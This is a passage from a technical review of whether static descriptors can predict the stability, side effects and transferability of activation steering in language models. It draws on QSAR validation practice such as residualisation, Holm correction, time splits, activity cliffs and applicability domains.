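Effect size is a particular concern for SAE features. A weak push may have an inconsistent effect simply because it is weak, so a descriptor that predicts the size of an effect could appear to predict its stability. Duan tested this by residualisation. He fitted a regression that predicts each feature's stability from nuisance variables:

stability = γ₀ + γ₁ × effect size + γ₂ × steering strength + γ₃ × natural activation + remainder

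Natural activation is how strongly the feature normally fires. Steering strength was 1 for every feature in the main experiment, so correcting for it had no effect. Duan then tried to predict the part of stability that these variables don't explain. The table shows the rank correlations before and after this correction. "Signed" and "absolute" are the two versions of stability.

| Setting | Combined, signed | Combined, absolute | Geometry only, signed |
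|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.37 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.39 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.07 |

The combined descriptors kept most of their predictive power in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but not in Gemma. Gemma's remaining correlation of 0.24 for signed stability is still more than chance would usually give with 300 features, but the regression's predictions were worse than using the average (R² of −0.17). Absolute stability was unpredictable in Gemma even before the correction.

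The correlation between geometry alone and stability was less robust to the correction for effect size. It fell by more than half in Llama and nearly disappeared in Gemma. In Llama, the length of the decoder direction correlated with effect size at 0.73, as expected when every direction is multiplied by the same strength. If a user first scaled all the directions to the same length, length could no longer serve as a predictor. In Pythia, however, geometry predicted stability better after the correction, so effect size had been masking part of the relationship.

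The correction removes only linear relationships, and Duan applied it to stability, not to collateral spread. Larger effects push more later features past a fixed threshold, so the count of those features partly reflects effect size. For Llama, Duan also reports forecasts of this count divided by effect size. Dividing lowers the correlation from 0.63 to 0.47 for the combined descriptors and from 0.54 to 0.27 for geometry alone. About half of geometry's apparent ability to forecast collateral spread in Llama therefore seems to depend on effect size.

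### Many tests and rules set in advance

Before the screening test, Duan decided that a "strong" result would require the features predicted to be clean to beat those predicted to be messy on both stability and collateral spread, each at p < 0.05. This prevents a researcher from choosing the more flattering outcome afterwards. But four models and two outcomes make eight main tests, so the study also applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 8, the next by 7, and so on.

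The next table lists the five differences that were significant before correction. The last column shows whether the clean and messy groups had similar effect sizes when Duan steered them.

| Difference | p | p after correction | Similar effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, stability | 0.000004 | 0.00003 | Yes |
| GPT-2, collateral spread | 0.020 | 0.079 | Yes |
| Pythia, stability | 0.00000001 | 0.00000008 | No |
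| Gemma, collateral spread | 0.0018 | 0.009 | No |
| Llama, collateral spread | 0.00013 | 0.0008 | Yes |

Only stability in GPT-2 and collateral spread in Llama pass both checks. GPT-2's collateral result, the only one the study rated "strong", passes a more lenient correction (p = 0.032) but not Holm's. In Pythia, the clean features had effects about 14 per cent larger than the messy ones, which may partly explain why the clean features were more stable. The imbalance in Gemma was only about 2 per cent, but the difference in collateral spread was also small, at 4 per cent.

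Ong and colleagues fixed their list of 67 behaviours in advance and did not drop any to improve the results. They also set the accuracy a probe needed for inclusion before making any forecasts. On Gemma-3-4B, they tested 3,432 pairs of behaviours for side effects. At p < 0.05, about 172 pairs would look significant even if steering had no side effects. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 per cent, so at most about 56 of the 1,124 side effects that passed should be false. When they measured the effects on two separate halves of the prompts, at least 99 per cent of the 100 largest effects had the same sign in both.

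They chose the best version of cosine similarity after seeing the results, and they disclose this. Because cosine similarity is the rival method, the choice works against their own forecaster.

Billa switched to matched families after mixed families showed no significant correlation (p = 0.54), and reports both results. Counting this as two attempts would hardly affect the significance of the 0.86 correlation.

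### An audit of four studies

| Study | Independent cases | Descriptors or methods tried | How the winner was chosen | Controls | Shuffled-outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | 23 or 24 matched concepts per model; 5 families for comparing layers | Logit-lens accuracy, probe gap, sensitivity, vocabulary projection, tuned lens | Compared on the same concepts | Depth, prompt format | Yes for layers, but it ignores the trend with depth |
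| Bhattarai and Alhanai | 38 datasets from three sources, on six models | 4 | Compared on the same datasets | Layer, dataset | None reported |
| Duan | 300 features in each of four settings | 28 in three settings, about 20 in Llama | Main comparison and verdict rule fixed; best single descriptor picked afterwards | Effect size, natural activation, multiple tests | None reported |
| Ong and colleagues | 47 to 52 steered and 37 to 46 measured behaviours, many of them related | Propagation map, direct probe, several kinds of cosine similarity | Rules fixed in advance; tuning excluded the held-out behaviour | Random directions, answer length, multiple tests | Yes, 200 shuffles |

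Ong and colleagues ran the test closest to y-randomisation. They shuffled the measured effects within each held-out behaviour and recomputed the average correlation. But shuffling values one by one also breaks up groups of behaviours that move together, which makes the real result easier to distinguish from chance. They used a more suitable method to compare their forecaster with cosine similarity, a bootstrap that keeps related measurements together.

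A full shuffling test would probably confirm that Duan's result is not due to chance, as the large number of features already suggests. The test would be more informative for Bhattarai and Alhanai, if it moved each dataset's whole series of layers as a block. Neither test would require new steering experiments, because the studies have already measured the outcomes.

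## Do the predictors hold for new concepts, prompts and models?

The ranking of concepts by how easy they are to steer carries over fairly well to other models, and to prompts that differ only by an added instruction. This is encouraging for forecasting, but no published study appears to have fixed a predictor in advance and then tested it on new concepts in a new model. Such a test is important because in QSAR, many equations that looked predictive failed on new molecules.

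### Good cross-validation, poor prediction

Chemists often judge a QSAR by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each molecule from an equation fitted to all the others. The score is

q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

A perfect equation scores 1, and one that predicts no better than the average value scores about 0. Many chemists took a q² above 0.5 as proof that an equation could predict. Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002), in *Beware of q2!*, examined several datasets and found no correlation in any of them between q² and accuracy on separate test molecules. They concluded that a high q² is necessary but not sufficient for accurate prediction. Tropsha (2010) adds in a set of slides that only a small fraction of models with a q² above 0.6 predicted accurately.

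*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains why testing an equation on one held-out molecule at a time can be too easy. Many datasets contain only a few series of related molecules, so the equation is still fitted to close relatives of the molecule left out. Users then apply it to molecules from other series. Steering studies can have the same problem. If a forecaster is tested on "punchy answers" but has learned from the similar "minimal answers", the test is easier than predicting a new behaviour would be.

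*chemmodlab*, a paper on software for fitting such models, defends cross-validation because it tests each prediction on data left out of the fit, provided that every step, including the choice of descriptors, happens inside the procedure. Cross-validation also avoids relying on a single small external test set, which can give a misleading score by luck. But it doesn't help if the whole dataset lacks the kind of case that users will meet.

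Splitting the data by time comes closer to real use. In 2013, Robert Sheridan showed that random splits can overestimate how well a model will predict later compounds, and recommended training on older compounds and testing on newer ones. He also warned that leaving out whole classes of molecule can make a test harder than the predictions needed in ordinary drug development. In *SIMPD*, Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023) say the gold standard is to split compounds by the order in which chemists made or tested them.

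*Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* (Almendra and Falcao, 2026) compared these kinds of test on 14 public datasets. The models classified molecules as active or inactive. The table gives the average Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Here, a close relative is a molecule whose structural similarity to at least one training molecule is 0.60 or higher.

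| Test molecules | Cross-validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Random fifth, without close relatives | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Most recent publications | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Most recent publications, without close relatives | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Close similarity between training and test molecules explains part of the overoptimism, but the newer molecules were much harder to predict even under the same similarity limit. Public datasets combine results from many laboratories, so the laboratory tests may have changed over the years as well as the molecules. None of the four types of model that Almendra and Falcao tried consistently avoided the drop in performance.

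### Activity cliffs and steering cliffs

QSAR relies on the assumption that similar molecules have similar effects. Activity cliffs are pairs of similar molecules with very different effects, and Gerald Maggiora argued in a 2006 editorial that they help explain why QSAR often disappoints. Changing a single atom can change a molecule's binding strength a thousandfold, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*.

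Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, defined a cliff as a pair of molecules that are over 90 per cent similar on at least one of three measures but differ at least tenfold in potency. In most of their 30 datasets, more than a quarter of the molecules belonged to such a pair. All 24 methods they tested struggled with these molecules, and the neural networks generally did worse than simpler methods based on descriptors. Their 2023 correction fixed a software error in the data splitting, and the conclusions stayed the same. Chemists have since treated predicting cliffs as a separate task. *Large-scale prediction of activity cliffs using machine and deep learning methods*, for example, compares methods for predicting which pairs of molecules form one.

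A steering cliff would be two nearly identical vectors with very different effects. None of the main forecasting studies tested for these, but geometry shows they are possible. By the first-order formula, the effect of a vector of fixed length depends on its cosine with the gradient. If that cosine is 0.05, the vector is about 87 degrees from the gradient. A second vector of the same length, with a cosine of 0.97 to the first, is 14 degrees from it and so can be anywhere from 73 to 101 degrees from the gradient. Its effect can therefore be up to six times as large as the first vector's (a cosine of 0.29) or in the opposite direction (a cosine as low as −0.19).

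Such a large change requires the small difference between the vectors to lie almost exactly along the gradient, which is unlikely if the difference is random. Azizi and colleagues' work on curvature comes closest to a real example, since their edited vectors steered better than the nearly identical originals. But Ong and colleagues got their best forecasts by copying the side effects of the most similar behaviour already measured, which would not work if small differences between vectors caused such large changes everywhere.

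When concepts with similar scores respond very differently to steering, the cause is sometimes just a missing descriptor. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa found a logit-lens accuracy of 0.21 for the "solid" and "liquid" family and 0.27 for "even" and "odd", but steering raised the target's probability by 14.6 percentage points in the first family and only 0.6 points in the second. The vector for solids and liquids was over eight times as long, and its target word ranked first when Billa projected it onto the vocabulary, whereas the parity vector did not point at "odd". A user who checked either the vectors' lengths or their projections would have had some warning that steering would work less well for parity.

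SAEs would make it easy to search properly for cliffs. Large dictionaries should contain many pairs of features with very similar decoder directions. A researcher could steer with each feature in a pair separately, at the same strength, and count how often the effects differ.

### When is a new case too unfamiliar?

An applicability domain is meant to show users when to distrust a prediction. The simplest method checks whether each descriptor lies within its range in the training data. This can miss a case whose values are each within range but unusual in combination, such as a very long vector for a concept with very low separation. Distance methods catch more of these cases by measuring how far the new case is from its nearest neighbours in the training data.

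Leverage measures the distance from the centre of the training data, relative to how widely those data are spread. For an equation with one descriptor,

h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / [(n − 1) × sd²]

Here n is the number of training cases, x is the new value, and sd is the standard deviation. Chemists usually distrust predictions with a leverage above 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors.

Suppose a researcher has fitted a line to 24 concepts whose descriptor has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The limit is 3 × 2/24, or 0.25. A new concept with a value of 0.5 has a leverage of

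1/24 + 0.2² / (23 × 0.04) = 0.042 + 0.043 ≈ 0.09

so it is inside the domain. For a value of 0.9, the calculation is

1/24 + 0.6² / (23 × 0.04) = 0.042 + 0.391 ≈ 0.43

which is outside it. The limit falls at about 0.74.

If the line continued beyond the data, crossing this limit would add little error, because the standard error of a prediction is proportional to √(1 + h), which rises only from 1.04 to 1.20 between the two examples. The main risk is that the relationship stops being linear outside the measured range. Errors can also vary inside the domain. Clark notes in *DPRESS* that they are often not equally large for all compounds.

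Leverage also depends only on the descriptor values in the equation. A concept with a value of 0.3 has the lowest possible leverage, even if it comes from a different model or the user wants free text instead of a one-word answer. A domain for steering would therefore have to specify the model, the layers, how the vector is made and the kind of prompt, as well as a range of descriptor values.

None of the main forecasting studies defines a domain that would tell a user whether a new concept or feature is too unfamiliar for its predictor. Billa's practical advice comes fairly close. The method covers single-token answers, and steering may be weak if the target has fewer than ten prompts, the concept has many possible answers, or the model divides its probability among near-synonyms. Billa also warns that the thresholds may need adjusting for larger models.

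Khan and colleagues report two limits of their geometric descriptors. On Qwen3-8B, geometry predicted whether a feature would respond to steering, but not how much strength the responsive features needed. They link this to how the SAE was trained, but the cause is uncertain because both the model and the type of SAE differed from those in the other experiments. The relationship also weakened in deep layers, where steering often required more strength than they had tested, so this could be a limit of the measurements rather than of the geometry. Both limits describe failures they had already seen, and would need to be checked on other models before being used as rules.

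### New prompts

Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors still work when the prompt changes. They made vectors from ordinary multiple-choice questions, then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, in the user's message or the system prompt. Across behaviours, the rank correlation between steerability on the original and altered prompts was 0.891 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Steering was weaker on average with the altered prompts, especially in Qwen.

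These correlations compare steerability across prompts and don't test any predictor, but they suggest how much weaker a prediction might be on new prompts. Suppose a descriptor has a correlation of 0.7 with steerability on the original prompts, and is related to steerability on the new prompts only through steerability on the original ones. Its expected correlation with steerability on the new prompts is then roughly 0.62 for Llama (0.7 × 0.89) and 0.48 for Qwen (0.7 × 0.69).

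A static descriptor may also help predict which vectors will transfer. Tan and colleagues compared how strongly the unsteered model favoured the desired answer in the two prompt settings. They measured transfer by dividing the vector's slope on the new prompts by the slope of a vector made from those prompts:

relative steerability = (slope of the old vector on the new prompts) / (slope of a new vector on the new prompts)

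Vectors tended to transfer worse when the model's behaviour differed more between the settings, but this difference was a weak predictor, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The pattern is inconvenient because users often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do, where transfer tends to be worse.

Changing the whole style of question is a harder test. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) made vectors for nine behaviours from multiple-choice questions and tried them on 540 new questions that resembled what users might ask. Half of these offered a choice between two options, and the rest were open-ended. The vectors worked on the original kind of question in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, but made no obvious difference on the new questions.

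Hao and colleagues may have missed some successes because they multiplied a score for the behaviour by a score for coherence and averaged the result over all nine behaviours. A few behaviours could have responded without moving the average much, and a loss of coherence could have cancelled out a gain in the behaviour. Even so, their finding is a reason for caution about the studies of separation by Braun and by Bhattarai and Alhanai, which measured steerability mainly on multiple-choice questions. If a vector has no effect outside that format, a descriptor that predicts its multiple-choice effect is of little use in other formats.

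Choosing the vector with the largest effect in one format can be a mistake. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared function vectors with concept vectors, which come from parts of the model that represent a concept similarly across formats. The test prompts mixed examples of antonyms with English-to-French translations, and the vectors were meant to steer the model towards antonyms. Function vectors had larger effects when the prompts used to make them had the same format as the test. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but these were more consistent across formats. A function vector made from French prompts could also make the model give the antonym in French.

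### New concepts

The main studies differ in how new their test cases were.

| Study | What was new in the test | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Billa | Two larger models, for checking the thresholds | Concept families and templates |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Questions | Behaviours, layers and models |
| Duan | SAE features and passages | Model, layer and SAE |
| Ong and colleagues | One behaviour at a time | Model, judge and related behaviours |
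| Fan and colleagues | 30 of 150 concepts | Model, type of vector and judge |

Fan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on new concepts because they tested the same predictor, SteerBoost, on known and unseen ones. With difference-of-means vectors, it scored about 0.1 lower on the unseen concepts. But SteerBoost also uses a few steered tokens, so we can't infer from this how much a purely static predictor's score would drop.

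Duan's features are new in a narrower sense. They were not used to fit the regression, but they came from the same SAE as the features that were. The equivalent in chemistry would be to split one series of compounds at random into training and test sets. This is a sensible test for someone who wants to measure the effects of steering 240 features and rank the rest of the same SAE, which may well be the most practical use of these forecasts.

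Ong and colleagues left out each behaviour in turn, but many of their 67 behaviours affect answer length in similar ways. Leaving out all the behaviours related to brevity and forecasting them together would better test how well the method forecasts unfamiliar behaviours. They could do this with their existing measurements.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) shows that much larger tests are possible. It presents a steering method, not a forecaster, but it held out 500 concepts from training and evaluated the method on 100 of them. To check that 100 were enough, it also evaluated the method on all 500. The average score across the 500 was 1.003 with a standard error of 0.010, so a random sample of 100 would have a standard error of about 0.022. That is precise enough to measure an average, but comparing two forecasters takes more concepts.

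### New models

Steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Tan and colleagues compared the steerability of the same behaviours in Llama and Qwen and found a rank correlation of 0.769, which fell to 0.586 with the altered prompts. A user could therefore make a reasonable guess about how steerable a behaviour is in one model from measurements on another, without any descriptor.

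In Billa's results, logit-lens accuracy on one model predicted the effect of steering on another with correlations of 0.64 to 0.88. Billa suggests using a small model to screen concepts for a large one, since accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B had a correlation of 0.85 with the steering effect on Llama-3.1-8B. But Billa used almost the same concept families on every model. The natural comparison is with the steering effect measured on the small model, which is also easy to obtain. If that effect predicts the large model's results equally well, logit-lens accuracy adds little.

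The descriptor also works less well on very small models. Across the Pythia series, its correlation with the steering effect was 0.42 for the model with 160 million parameters, 0.71 and 0.68 for the next two sizes, and 0.86 for the two largest (2.8 and 6.9 billion). The smallest model had fewer steerable concepts, which leaves less variation to predict. The main forecasting studies stop at 14 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the trend continues in much larger models.

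Transferring a ranking is easier than transferring an amount. A straight line fitted to Billa's 24 published pairs of values for Gemma-2-2B gives

predicted rise in probability = 0.002 + 0.29 × logit-lens accuracy

On Llama-3.1-8B, the continent family has an accuracy of 0.70. The line predicts a rise of about 21 percentage points at that accuracy, but the measured rise was 77 points. The leverage of this case is about 0.5, twice the limit, so a domain check would have flagged it. Golbraikh and Tropsha wanted external tests to catch errors of this kind, which a rank correlation can't detect. Their criteria, as listed in *Computational investigation of unsaturated ketone derivatives as MAO-B inhibitors*, require a slope between measured and predicted values of 0.85 to 1.15.

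The useful range of steering strengths doesn't transfer well between models either. In the multiple-choice tests by Hao and colleagues, steering helped at strengths of up to about 2 in Llama 3 8B and up to about 6 in Llama 3 70B, although the largest effect was similar in both. A strength limit learned from the 8B model would therefore be too low for the 70B model.

For SAE features, a regression fitted to the descriptors beat the simple baselines in all four settings, but the best descriptor changed from one setting to the next. Duan describes this as the method transferring without the mechanism. Duan fitted a new regression in each setting, so the study doesn't show that coefficients from GPT-2 would work on Gemma. They probably wouldn't, because the dictionaries have different geometry. Decoder directions were most crowded in GPT-2 and Pythia. They were much less crowded in Gemma, but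 far more of its features were active together.

Duan's four settings differ in both the model and the type of SAE, so differences in their results could come from either. In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Duan changed only the dictionary size, replacing SAEs of about 32,000 features with versions four times as large. The combined descriptors' lead over firing frequency fell slightly, from 0.45 to 0.42, but their lead over how strongly a feature fires fell from 0.39 to 0.27. Screening for clean features also became less reliable. The screen reduced collateral spread with the smaller dictionary, but with the larger one it improved only stability, and only when it used the direct-logit footprint. A user who changes the SAE should therefore check the screen again, even if the model stays the same.

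Architectural properties don't seem to predict which models respond to steering. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It compared one method, function vectors, with giving the model five worked examples. With default settings, function vectors reached at least 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with the examples in only 20 per cent of the combinations of model and task. Searching for the best layer, strength and number of attention heads raised this share to 52 per cent. The paper examined the number of layers, vocabulary size, attention type and several other properties, but found no pattern that explained which models responded.

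### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would begin with a frozen predictor. Its developers would publish the descriptors, the equation with its coefficients, the rules for choosing a layer and a steering strength, the definition of success, and the range of cases where they expect the predictor to work (its applicability domain). After that, they could compute descriptors for new cases but change nothing else.

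Someone other than the predictor's developers should then choose the concepts, preferably after publication, and include whole families of concepts unlike those used to build the predictor. The models should include some from other developers and, as a time split, some released later. The study should test new concepts on new models, because existing studies mostly change only one of the two. Testing each vector on both multiple-choice questions and free text would show whether the forecast holds across formats.

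The predictor would have to beat some simple alternatives:

| Baseline | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| A fixed layer, such as the second-to-last | The descriptor only reflects depth |
| Length of the steering vector | The descriptor only reflects the size of the push |
| The target's probability without steering | The descriptor only reflects how natural the answer is |
| The same concept's measured effect in a small model | The descriptor adds nothing to an easy experiment |
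| Steering at one strength on ten prompts | A short trial does the job better |

The results should include error sizes as well as rank correlations, and should separate cases inside the applicability domain from those outside it. If the errors are equally large in both groups, the domain doesn't help identify reliable predictions. A user would also want to know how many of the ten concepts with the best forecasts could actually be steered.

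A correlation measured on only a few concepts is imprecise. With 24 concepts, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.81, which is too wide to choose between methods. With 100 concepts, the interval is 0.46 to 0.71. Researchers would need several hundred concepts to tell a predictor with a correlation of 0.6 from a baseline with 0.5, although scoring both on the same concepts usually reduces the number needed.

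Steering towards 500 concepts at nine strengths on 20 prompts takes 90,000 answers per model, or 270,000 for three models. Fan and colleagues generated more than five times as many for ASTEER.
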